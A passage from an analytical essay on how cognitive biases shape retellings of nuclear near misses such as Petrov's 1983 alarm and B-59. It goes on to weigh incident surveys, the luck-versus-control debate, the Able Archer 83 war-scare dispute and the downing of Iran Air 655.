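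Fischhoff ran six experiments of this kind on four events, with 80 to 100 students in each. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an ending more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Most of the endings he told them about were false, so real knowledge of the events cannot explain the pattern. On average, hearing of an ending roughly doubled its odds. At that rate, someone who would have given an event a 50% chance would give it about 67% after being told it had happened.

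The outcome the students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. They rated the relevance of each part of the passage on a seven-point scale. The remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.8 among those who had read of a British victory and 4.1 among those who had read of a Gurkha one. If the same effect holds for people retelling Petrov's story, they would emphasize the facts that fit its ending. A likely example is the ground radars, which some writers list among his reasons although they can hardly have helped him decide.

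Trying to ignore the ending hardly helps. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students did. He asked 94 more to guess how uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A reader who tries to see the alert as Petrov saw it will probably get only a little closer to his view.

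Witnesses can make the same error about their own past judgments. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. For events they thought had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

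Bethe's memory of complete certainty at Trinity fits this pattern, since Teller treated the question as less settled in a letter of October 1945. Petrov's account fits it badly. As the years passed, hindsight should have made him remember being more certain, but in 2015 he said he had put the odds at 50-50.

### How large the hindsight effect is

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers that featured the bias, on subjects from labour disputes to medical diagnosis. The count shows how popular the idea is, but not how strong the effect is. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, and Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, each pooled the results of many experiments to measure the effect's strength. Two more recent teams repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students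 tried to ignore the ending. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found the effect, and Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, working in Brazil, did not.

The table gives the size of the effect as *d*, the gap between the average answers of people who know the ending and people who don't, divided by the usual spread of answers within a group.

| Source | Evidence | Size of the effect (*d*) |
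|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies | About 0.35, converted from a correlation of 0.17 |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies | 0.39 |
| Chen and colleagues | 890 people, Fischhoff's second experiment | 0.60 |
| Chen and colleagues | 608 people, a related experiment of 1977 | 0.40 |
| Seda and colleagues | 431 people, Fischhoff's second experiment | 0.12, pooling all comparisons |

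If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that someone who knows the ending will rate it as more likely than someone who doesn't about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The bias is modest, and many individuals will show no sign of it.

The replication record is also a little better than it looks. FORRT lists two failures, by Seda and colleagues and by Pinto in 2024. These may well be a thesis and the article that came out of it, since both studied depressive symptoms and reported the failure in nearly the same words. If so, there is one success and one failure, and the success had twice as many participants. Seda's team also divided its 431 participants among several groups, which makes a small effect easy to miss.

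The averages in the table probably overstate hindsight bias in historical retellings. Guilbault and her colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions (quiz items with factual answers), and smaller effects for good or bad endings than for neutral ones. A nuclear near miss is a real event, and its ending is not neutral. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias would change the decisions of between none and about a quarter of people, depending on the circumstances.

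Some of the effect may be part of learning rather than an error. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis and colleagues, 2025) followed up earlier work in which people misremembered their old estimates as closer to the truth, even when they had learned only about other objects of the same kind. Their estimates of new objects also improved. Updating a belief and forgetting the old one may be parts of the same process. A reader who learns about Petrov's alarm learns something true about how a satellite can fail, and may then find it hard to imagine not knowing it.

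Hindsight bias tends to help the debunkers of the popular stories. Everyone knows that no war came, so the bias should make peace look more likely than it was, the alarm look more obviously false and Petrov look less necessary. It therefore doesn't explain why the popular stories are so dramatic. Podvig's confidence that nobody would have pressed the button, Voorhees's rejection of luck and Bethe's "impossible" all fit what the experiments predict. Each of them has his own evidence, which the bias doesn't refute, but a sceptic who finds the other ending hard to imagine shouldn't treat that difficulty as further evidence.

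### Decisions judged by their results

Outcome bias explains more of the admiration. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 medical decisions, many of them in pairs that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. The students rated the successful decision higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed one higher in 9%. In the rest, they rated the two equally, often because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

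The 2023 replication avoided that problem by showing each of its 692 participants only one version of the bypass case. People rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, the average was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, the averages were still 1.71 and 0.96, though these figures are rough because the group was so small. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, which describes a study of how pilots evaluate past decisions, suggests that experience does not remove the bias.

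At Trinity this bias favours the people who went ahead. The air did not burn, so the decision to test looks prudent, and a listener who knows only this has no reason to ask how good the wartime calculations were. The physicists have a good defence because they could estimate before the test how far the bomb would fall short of the dangerous temperature, and the fact that everyone survived adds little to that defence.

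Petrov and Arkhipov are famous for something they did not do. One of Baron and Hershey's later experiments tested how people judge a choice when they know how the rejected option would have turned out. Forty students rated choices between sums of money on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man took $200 for certain instead of an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his choice at 15.1 if they read that the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 if they read that it would have won, although his choice and his reasons were the same. Across all such pairs, cautious choices were rated about five points higher when the other option would have turned out worse.

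A storyteller who describes nuclear war as the certain alternative is therefore likely to make Petrov's judgement look wiser. The students in the experiment knew what the man had missed because it was in their instructions. But nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done with a confirmed alarm, so the storyteller is presenting an imagined disaster as a known one. The same applies to B-59, where five separate things would have had to go wrong before the world was at war.

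Baron and Hershey also suggested, but did not test, that people treat luck as a personal quality, as though some decision-makers could sense what was coming. If they are right, this would help explain why writers focus more on Petrov's "funny feeling in my gut" than on his knowledge of the software.

### Credit to one person

Participants in the replication also rated how responsible the decision-maker was. The researchers expected higher ratings after failures, but on a seven-point scale the average was 6.01 after a success and 5.51 after a failure. People thus seem to give a decision-maker more credit when things turn out well, and the same happens on a much larger scale in the versions where Petrov saved the world "single-handedly" or it "all came down to Arkhipov". The difference was only half a point, though, and it came from one surgical case. The replication's discussion also cites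 a study of road accidents in which people held a driver more responsible when the damage was severe.

In answer to another of its questions, people who read that the operation had succeeded were more inclined to think that most others would have made the same choice, by 4.04 to 3.78 on a five-point scale. This conflicts with the usual telling of Petrov's night, in which any other officer would have obeyed the computer. If success only made the choice seem normal, listeners would expect another officer to have done the same. The idea that only Petrov could have done it must have come from somewhere else, and his own remark to the BBC about his colleagues is an obvious source.

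For *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich examined business press coverage of companies and ran experiments in which people explained a company's results. Both writers and participants gave leadership more weight when a company had done very well or very badly than when its results were ordinary. People seem to want large effects to have large causes, but a result alone cannot show what the leader contributed.

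The survival of civilisation is as large an effect as there is, so these stories should credit a single hero even where the record shows that several people were involved. Retellings of the B-59 incident credit Arkhipov and leave out Savitsky, who took the advice, Morgan, who sent the apology, and the officer in charge of the warhead. The film *Oppenheimer* similarly gives the famous assurance about Trinity to Oppenheimer, although Bethe, Teller and Konopinski did the calculations. But Meindl and his colleagues were writing about people who ran companies, and neither Petrov nor Arkhipov ran anything comparable, so applying their result to a duty officer is an analogy.

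### Near misses that reassure

Some experiments suggest that near-miss stories may make listeners less careful, although the people who tell them usually hope for the opposite. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed differently from both, even though chance had made the difference between the near miss and the failure.

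In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and received estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. According to Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material, the two groups' briefings were otherwise identical, and the students among the participants were playing for payoffs. Those who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but they felt safer.

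Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) later argued in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. They found that people who think of it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risk. Thinking of it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health professionals, calls a near miss "resilient" if good prevention averted the harm and "vulnerable" if dumb luck did. Different people can see the same event either way, and most find near misses reassuring.

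Petrov's story can be read both ways. People who are told that the world survived because the right man happened to be on shift should become more cautious, since they are hearing about luck. If they are told that a good officer was on duty and did his job, they may conclude that there will always be such an officer. Tallinn's wish for "more people like Arkhipov" could leave an audience with either idea.

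Podvig's account, which includes several levels of command and radars, describes about as resilient a near miss as there can be. These experiments suggest that it would make readers feel safer about nuclear weapons, perhaps safer than they should, even if every detail is correct. People worried about nuclear war therefore have a motive to prefer the dramatic version, but that is no reason to think it is true.

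People also differ in how they react to near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that predicted whether someone would see a near miss as a warning or a comfort. How people with different reactions influence one another in a group is an open question, according to a summary of the research on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site about disasters. This is a serious gap in applying the research to the 1983 alarm, which several officers at different command posts would have had to judge.

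The Soviet armed forces seem to have avoided the trap on that occasion. In 1984 they stationed a satellite over the Atlantic, as one would expect from an organisation that had taken the false alarm as a warning. Tinsley has since written that lucky near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, and that organisations often fail to learn from them. This may be true, but it only describes what came before disasters. To judge how alarming a near miss should be, one would also need to count the near misses that no disaster followed.

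### Experts and "it almost happened"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts' theories affect their judgment of how close a close call was. For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he questioned professional observers of world politics. They tended to reject the claim that history had almost gone another way when that claim threatened a theory they held. When one of their own forecasts had failed, they tended to accept that it had almost come true. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions.

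This predicts a split much like the one over the missile crisis. A scholar who thinks nuclear weapons make leaders careful will tend to find B-59 less dangerous than it looked, and one who thinks such weapons are bound to go off by accident will tend to find it more dangerous. Tetlock's work does not show that Voorhees or Savranskaya reasoned this way, but it gives readers reason to ask each of them what evidence would change their mind.

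Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow later asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis itself, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). Experts who considered specific scenarios for a violent ending judged such an ending more likely than experts who considered all violent endings as a single category. Some gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. A detailed story, such as the account of the heat, fainting sailors and shouting captain on B-59, can thus raise the apparent risk without adding any evidence that the events in it were likely.

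Hindsight makes the real ending look inevitable, and vivid scenarios make it look as if the alternatives nearly happened. Enough experience could correct both errors. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, an essay on how leaders misjudge risk, contrasts nuclear crises with short-term rain forecasting, where people learn quickly because they soon find out whether they were right. Experts on nuclear crises have very few cases to learn from, and people often dismiss a failed prediction as a one-off.

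### Stories passed from person to person

The experiments described so far concern one person's judgement, but stories are usually retold by many people in turn. The classic work on such retelling is the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). In one of his methods, a reader wrote down a story from memory, the next person read that version and wrote down what they remembered, and so on. A Native American tale that Bartlett gave to English readers became shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, and the ghosts, which were important in the original, tended to drop out.

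Odd or hard-to-explain details should therefore disappear first, and the rest should move towards a familiar plot. Many of the changes to the three stories fit this pattern. The famous version of B-59 omits the signals officer who got stuck with his lamp, and turns a consultation between officers into a vote with one man holding out. Many accounts leave out Petrov's two telephone calls, so he seems to be alone with the machine. Compton's limit for an acceptable risk has become a calculated probability.

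Bartlett's readers had only their memories to go on, though, while a journalist can look things up. Some errors in the retellings come from copying a mistaken source exactly, not from misremembering, and an afternoon's checking would catch them. The literature on hindsight has such errors too. A forum post called *Hindsight bias* credits the Gurkha experiment to "Fischhoff and Beyth (1975)", but Fischhoff published it alone, and his paper with Beyth that year was about Nixon's trips.

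### From the laboratory to the stories

These experiments differ from the three stories in ways that limit what the experiments can explain. Most participants spent a few minutes on a case that did not concern them, and many were students. In the bypass case they knew the odds, 8%, whereas no one knows the odds for 1983. The replication had no group that rated the decision without hearing the result, so its figures cannot show whether success raises people's opinion of a decision, failure lowers it, or both. These results can help explain the praise for Petrov only if success raises people's opinion.

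Some supposed consequences of these biases are also less well supported than the biases themselves. Psychologists have long supposed that hindsight makes people more confident about their next decision, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, a doctoral dissertation written to test this idea, found no earlier evidence for it. It is too early to say that anyone who has read about Petrov will be overconfident at the next alarm. Experiments on people in general also can't settle whether Orlov remembered Savitsky's order correctly, which still has to be judged by comparing his memory with Leonenko's.

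In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, which agrees with Guilbault's finding that experimenters' attempts to reduce it had not worked. He thought that helping people to reconstruct how things looked at the time might do better. For Petrov, that would mean setting out the five launches the computer reported, its highest reliability rating and the empty sky on the monitors, and asking readers to decide before they learn what happened. The title *The Man Who Saved the World* gives away the outcome, so a writer who tries this would need a different one.

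## Surveys of nuclear near misses and the dispute over luck

An account of Petrov's night, however fair, cannot show how often such alarms occur or what usually stops them. That requires a collection of cases. Scholars have compiled several, but they disagree about whether the record shows luck or competence, partly because they chose their cases differently.

### How the collections chose their cases

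In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to test two theories about dangerous technology, without trying to list every near miss. Optimists hold that good design, training and backup safeguards can make accidents extremely rare. Pessimists expect any system with many closely linked parts to fail sooner or later in a way nobody planned for.

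Sagan examined the missile crisis, the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber in Greenland in 1968, and false alarms at the American air defence headquarters in 1979 and 1980. He thought the record fitted the pessimists' view better. The bomber, for example, had been monitoring an early-warning radar as a precaution against surprise attack, which brought nuclear bombs close to a site whose sudden silence might be mistaken for an attack. According to *What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos, 2025), Sagan named luck as a factor in the peaceful end of the missile crisis but did not want to overstate it.

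*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the London think tank Chatham House, lists 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002, including Petrov's alarm and the voyage of the four Soviet submarines. Its criterion was that someone had contemplated using nuclear weapons and had nearly done so through misjudgement or misperception. It therefore leaves out accidents with bombs and losses of nuclear material. It also leaves out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because the evidence suggested that each side had escalated as a deliberate hedge.

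Lewis and her colleagues did not apply this rule evenly. Their table gives "conflict escalation" as the only cause of four incidents: the readiness of British nuclear forces during the missile crisis, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, and two confrontations between India and Pakistan. Their reason for excluding Berlin might also apply to some of these. They concluded that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, had several times "saved the day".

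The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed a wider range of cases in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He examined at least 37 episodes since 1945, 12 of them technical incidents. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been responsible, prudent and careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

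Both methods favour the conclusions their users reached. Lewis and her colleagues kept only cases they judged to have nearly ended in nuclear use, so their list cannot show how often an alarm was harmless. Tertrais included episodes that others had alleged to be crises, and the more weak allegations a reviewer includes, the safer the typical case looks. The typical case also matters less than the worst ones. If 35 of 37 episodes were nowhere near a war and the other two each had a one-in-ten chance of causing one, nearly all the danger would come from those two.

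### What a list adds and what it misses

The main advantage of surveys over single stories is that they show the same kind of failure recurring. Five of the 13 Chatham House cases are false warnings of attack. The first, in November 1962, arose from the espionage of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West. An exercise tape set off an American alert in 1979, and a faulty computer chip set off another in 1980. Petrov's alarm followed in 1983, and in 1995 Russian officers mistook a research rocket for a possible attack. The causes were all different, and nobody fired. Petrov's alarm therefore belongs to a recurring type, which matters even if he was not decisive.

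The 13 cases are not independent, however. Four date from October and November 1962 and two from the autumn of 1983. They also differ greatly in kind. A faulty chip and a border war in Kashmir, for example, may have little in common beyond the fear they caused. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that scholars tend to treat nuclear crises as events with a shared logic but disagree about what that logic is.

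Secrecy hides an unknown number of other cases. Lewis and her colleagues warned that the cases they found might be only a small part of the total. They had no incidents from China or North Korea, and they cautioned readers not to take that as a sign of safety. Britain and the United States may look more accident-prone than they are because they have released more information. Aghlani, in a later article on the same report, wrote that governments also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, so there are probably other near misses that nobody outside government knows about. Airlines, by contrast, investigate accidents openly and act on the results.

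That is likely, but the missing cases could change the picture in either direction. Closed archives probably contain both frightening incidents and many alarms that a technician dismissed within a minute. A safeguard that works quietly seldom produces a story. Even open archives will lack some dangers because nobody noticed them, such as a warhead fault that would have appeared only in a launch.

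Shortening a survey can also remove its cautions. A popular version on the Chatham House website, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), states that all four Soviet submarines sent to Cuba "were authorized to launch a nuclear attack independently from central command". The evidence about their orders is contradictory, and according to the best-supported account, the submarines needed special permission from Moscow.

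### Luck or control

Nuclear luck is the part of avoiding nuclear war that neither control nor good judgement explains. Several people who had worked with nuclear weapons came to believe in it. Kalanyos lists General George Lee Butler, the last head of the US Strategic Air Command, and Nikolai Leonov, who ran the KGB's work on Cuba. He also lists Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in 1962, who argued against the role of luck in the missile crisis until late in life.

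Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House team, has done most to turn this belief into a theory. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he complained that leaders had long acknowledged luck while scholars had no account of it, and offered what he called its first distinctive definition. He connects luck with the limits of control and knowledge. Kalanyos, building on his work, describes luck as a gap in risk management, where something gets past the safeguards that should have caught it but does not escalate, for reasons nobody had included in their calculations.

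Pelopidas also thinks that scholars suffer from a "survivability bias". They study a world in which nuclear war did not happen, so they readily give the credit to whatever controls were in place. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) he argued that the resulting overconfidence is dangerous, and that some of its sources are especially pronounced in France. The experiments on near misses support part of this argument, since people who knew of earlier lucky escapes took more risks in a simulation. In a paper on overconfidence, Chatham House adds that people who make nuclear decisions have few chances to learn from errors in their own estimates. It recommends "premortems", in which a group imagines that a weapon has gone off by accident and works backwards to the causes.

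By contrast, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a government could frighten an opponent by letting a situation get "somewhat out of hand". This assumes that leaders can raise or lower the chance of disaster more or less on purpose. Pelopidas and his colleague Kjølv Egeland object that Schelling was too quick to dismiss what nobody can predict or control.

Their objection has merit, but it makes nuclear luck hard to test. Kalanyos insists that nobody can measure, predict or control luck, yet he opens his article by stating as fact that luck kept human history from ending decades ago. If luck cannot be estimated, it is hard to see how he knows this or what historical evidence would change his mind. He avoids the problem by asking whether leaders believed they had been lucky, and suggests that this belief may make them more cautious. That is a sensible question for historians,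 but the answer would not show whether the leaders were right.

Part of the disagreement with Tertrais is about words. Lewis and her colleagues count it as luck when an officer breaks the rules and prevents a disaster, because nobody designed the system to depend on him. Tertrais could cite the same officer as an example of a prudent person in charge. But whether most officers in that post would have done the same is a factual question. If they would, the credit belongs to selection and training. Petrov was standing in for a friend that night, so his presence was partly chance, but nobody knows how rare his judgement was.

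Wheeler and Williams, in *Surviving the Unmanageable*, argue that empathy, restraint and clear communication helped to keep Cold War crises from becoming nuclear wars, but they doubt that these will be enough now that there are more nuclear powers and faster, more confusing technology. They want governments to concentrate on preventing crises. *How Dangerous?*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, is more sceptical about explanations of any kind. It argues that nobody should be confident about why a thermonuclear war has never happened, since historians have millions of pages on the First World War and still disagree about its causes.

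### How dangerous the missile crisis was

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, accepts that this estimate may have been too pessimistic, but finds it sobering that a leader who believed it would still choose confrontation.

In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Radchenko doubts that such figures mean much. He writes that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen, and that there is no objective measurement of "the brink". He looks instead at what the leaders intended and what their officers could do. He finds no sign that Khrushchev meant to fire nuclear weapons from Cuba, and notes that Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro hinted at a nuclear strike.

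It is less clear whether Issa Pliyev, the commander of the Soviet forces in Cuba, ever had the authority to use nuclear weapons. A draft order of 8 September 1962 would have let him use short-range ones against an American landing, but nobody signed or sent it. On 22 October Moscow explicitly forbade him to use any nuclear weapon without further permission. Radchenko concludes that Pliyev probably never had the authority, but admits that a lot depends on the word "probably". Even without authority, an officer might have been physically able to fire the weapons.

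His point about the brink applies to both sides. Someone who says that the world was seconds from destruction is claiming to know how close it came, and so is Tertrais when he calls an incident "very distant". Radchenko comes close to making such a claim himself. He judges today's world probably less dangerous than that of 1962, because Washington and Moscow now have secure communications and forces that can survive an attack. This is defensible, since one can compare the safeguards of two periods without giving a probability for either. But he also calls unauthorised launches "practically unthinkable", the kind of confidence that worries Pelopidas.

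Radchenko cites the autumn of 2022 as an example of the safeguards working. Washington thought Russia might be preparing to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and quickly contacted the Kremlin with threats and reassurances. He grants that nobody yet knows whether Putin intended to use one. If Putin didn't, the episode shows that the two governments could talk, but not that talking prevented anything.

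His explanation of why historians and the public prefer the dramatic version applies to the whole crisis as much as to B-59. But having a motive to exaggerate does not mean someone did, and the officials who ran the nuclear forces have an equally obvious motive to say they were always in control.

### Able Archer 83: the case for a war scare

The most closely argued dispute over a single entry is about Able Archer 83, an exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Its nuclear phase ran from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm. Relations between NATO and the Soviet Union were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and NATO was about to station new American missiles in Western Europe.

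In the strongest version of the story, Soviet leaders suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first. The story began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases, and he concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to a first strike had begun. He linked the telegram to RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project that looked for signs of a coming nuclear attack.

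American documents later seemed to confirm the fear. Leonard Perroots was intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe in 1983. In January 1989, shortly before he retired, he warned in a memo that the exercise could have led to "a potentially disastrous situation". A presidential advisory board investigated and concluded in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, that American actions might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". The State Department published the memo in February 2021. In it, Perroots reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

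Perroots had advised his commander, General Billy Minter, not to raise the American alert in reply. Because of this advice, *Apocalypse Averted* (Kaplan, 2021) calls him the "single American officer" without whom the exercise might easily have become a shooting war. The claim has the same form as the ones about Petrov and Arkhipov. Minter gets little credit for taking the advice, as Savitsky does for listening to Arkhipov.

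The National Security Archive has collected evidence from the Soviet side. In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Eight days after the exercise ended, Defence Minister Ustinov wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment. He may have wanted to frighten Western readers, so a confidential military journal that repeated the point in February 1984 is better evidence. The Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. It claims only that the confrontation raised the risk of war by miscalculation, which is a much weaker claim than Kaplan's.

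### Miles's reply

In his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles argues that there was no war scare. He first challenges the sources. Four books carry Gordievsky's account, but together they provide only one witness. Nobody has found the telegram, and KGB officers who were in the Washington embassy do not remember it.

RYaN was also far from ready. A month before the exercise, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The Soviet bloc's spies did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The signs they considered included full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

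Miles also cites what Soviet-bloc officials wrote and did. East German analysts knew the script of the exercise in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about it. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was lost, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business. Andropov was ill, and his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his bedside. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. Officers who feared that the exercise was cover for an attack would hardly have relaxed then.

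This is a strong case that Soviet leaders were not afraid, because it draws on several archives and on how the leaders behaved. The case is weaker for the air bases. Miles wrote before the Perroots memo came out, and he described the Soviet response as "certain steps" in individual military districts, which sounds milder than an air army preparing nuclear weapons. He still called the scare a myth a month after the memo appeared, in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021).

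Other parts of his argument also need correction. He says that Able Archer 83 was nothing new, but a British intelligence summary of March 1984 noted new message formats and said the changes made the exercise "of considerable interest to the Soviet authorities". He also cites Petrov's alarm, arguing that generals who expected an attack would not have accepted so quickly that it was false. He calls that alarm a "mass launch", but the computer reported five missiles, which were much easier to disbelieve than a mass launch would have been.

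Some of the Soviet officials who denied any scare may not have recognised the name Able Archer. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, could not remember it but recalled the larger NATO exercises around it as the dangerous ones. Yesin, the missile general, said that his forces went on "combat alert", but also that Soviet commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise. Both statements can be true, because armies often go on alert as a precaution, so the alert cannot settle the dispute.

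Even if Miles is right, nuclear peace may still be unstable. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 and how powerful a "match" the exercise was. An exercise that frightened nobody is weak evidence of what a more alarming event would have caused. He suggests that Petrov's alarm may be the more revealing test.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

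Kaplan and Miles contradict each other on at least one fact, the date the Soviet forces stood down. Records of that date and a few other matters would do more to settle the argument than further interviews.

| Question | Expected if Soviet commanders feared an attack | Expected if they saw a routine exercise |
|---|---|---|
| When did the 4th Air Army stand down? | After the exercise ended, as Kaplan writes | On 9 November, as Miles writes |
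| What reason did its orders give? | A possible NATO strike | The Soviet holiday on 7 November, or a normal response to an exercise |
| How did it respond to the exercises of 1981 and 1982? | With a much smaller alert | With a similar alert |
| What did Gordievsky's telegram say? | That a first strike might be under way | Nothing so definite, or it never existed |

Most of these records, if they survive, are in closed Russian archives, and the open archives in Eastern Europe have gaps. The historian Vojtech Mastny pointed out that the East German secret police shredded many files in late 1989 but spared those that made their agents look competent and peace-loving, which is a reason to be a little more careful with calm East German reports. Fraise and colleagues (2023), in *Able Archer*, reviewed the dispute and concluded that nobody can yet say how close a call it was.

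Access to the American evidence has recently worsened. The National Security Archive reported in November 2025 that the State Department had deleted 15 pages on Able Archer, including the Perroots memo, from its official history without announcing it. An appeals court had ruled the year before that the CIA could withhold the original memo. The Archive republished the pages, along with a CIA study of Warsaw Pact military thinking that nobody outside government had seen.

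The Archive takes the study as proof that the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning doctrine. If the Archive is right, this undermines Podvig's general claim that Moscow would always have waited for explosions, although the study records what American analysts believed, not what a Soviet leader would have done. The analysts admitted that they did not know how far Soviet agencies had created or exploited the war scare, or how far the fear was real.

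Belief in the scare had consequences whether or not the scare was real. On 18 November 1983 President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. Torigian notes that this belief was part of why Reagan sought steadier relations with Moscow. A mistaken near-miss story can therefore lead to a sensible policy, but the policy's success is not evidence that the story is true.

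The most useful survey for the wider dispute over luck and control would record what stopped each incident, whether anyone had put that obstacle there for the purpose, and how many other safeguards remained. If control was mostly responsible, planned checks should have stopped most incidents with others in reserve, as the ground radars were on Petrov's night. If it was mostly luck, many incidents should have ended through accidents like the signals officer getting stuck in B-59's hatch. The survey would also have to include the routine alarms that ended in the first minute, and only the governments that hold those files can supply them.

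## Similar decisions that ended badly

Every alarm in the surveys of nuclear near misses ended without a war, so none of them can show how a judgement like Petrov's might go wrong, but some smaller disasters can. Governments usually investigate when people die, so these disasters also left better evidence, including computer recordings, sworn testimony and memories that were days or weeks old instead of decades.

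Five cases that ended badly resemble the famous stories closely enough to compare: two airliners that air-defence crews shot down, a radar warning before Pearl Harbor, the last flight of the space shuttle *Challenger* and an American hydrogen bomb test. They were chosen because they ended badly, just as Petrov's admirers chose his case because it ended well, so they cannot show how often such judgements fail. But one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a trait always helps.

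### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian warplanes also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), in which Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's computers.

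The ship's radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles. One operator then briefly saw a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. He had left his equipment set to the distance of the airfield at Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. The ship's main system recorded only an ordinary code from the airliner, of the kind that civil flights use.

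Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was also directing the gun battle, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off the desks. He knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and that intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. The aircraft was flying towards him and ignoring his radio warnings. In the last 20 to 30 seconds he heard that it was descending, though it was climbing.

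Several people could have stopped Rogers. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. His chief adviser on air defence repeated the report of a descent without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him. Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed over the radio to the plan to fire but had no time to check what the aircraft was. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, the captain had judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because it would pass well away from his own ship.

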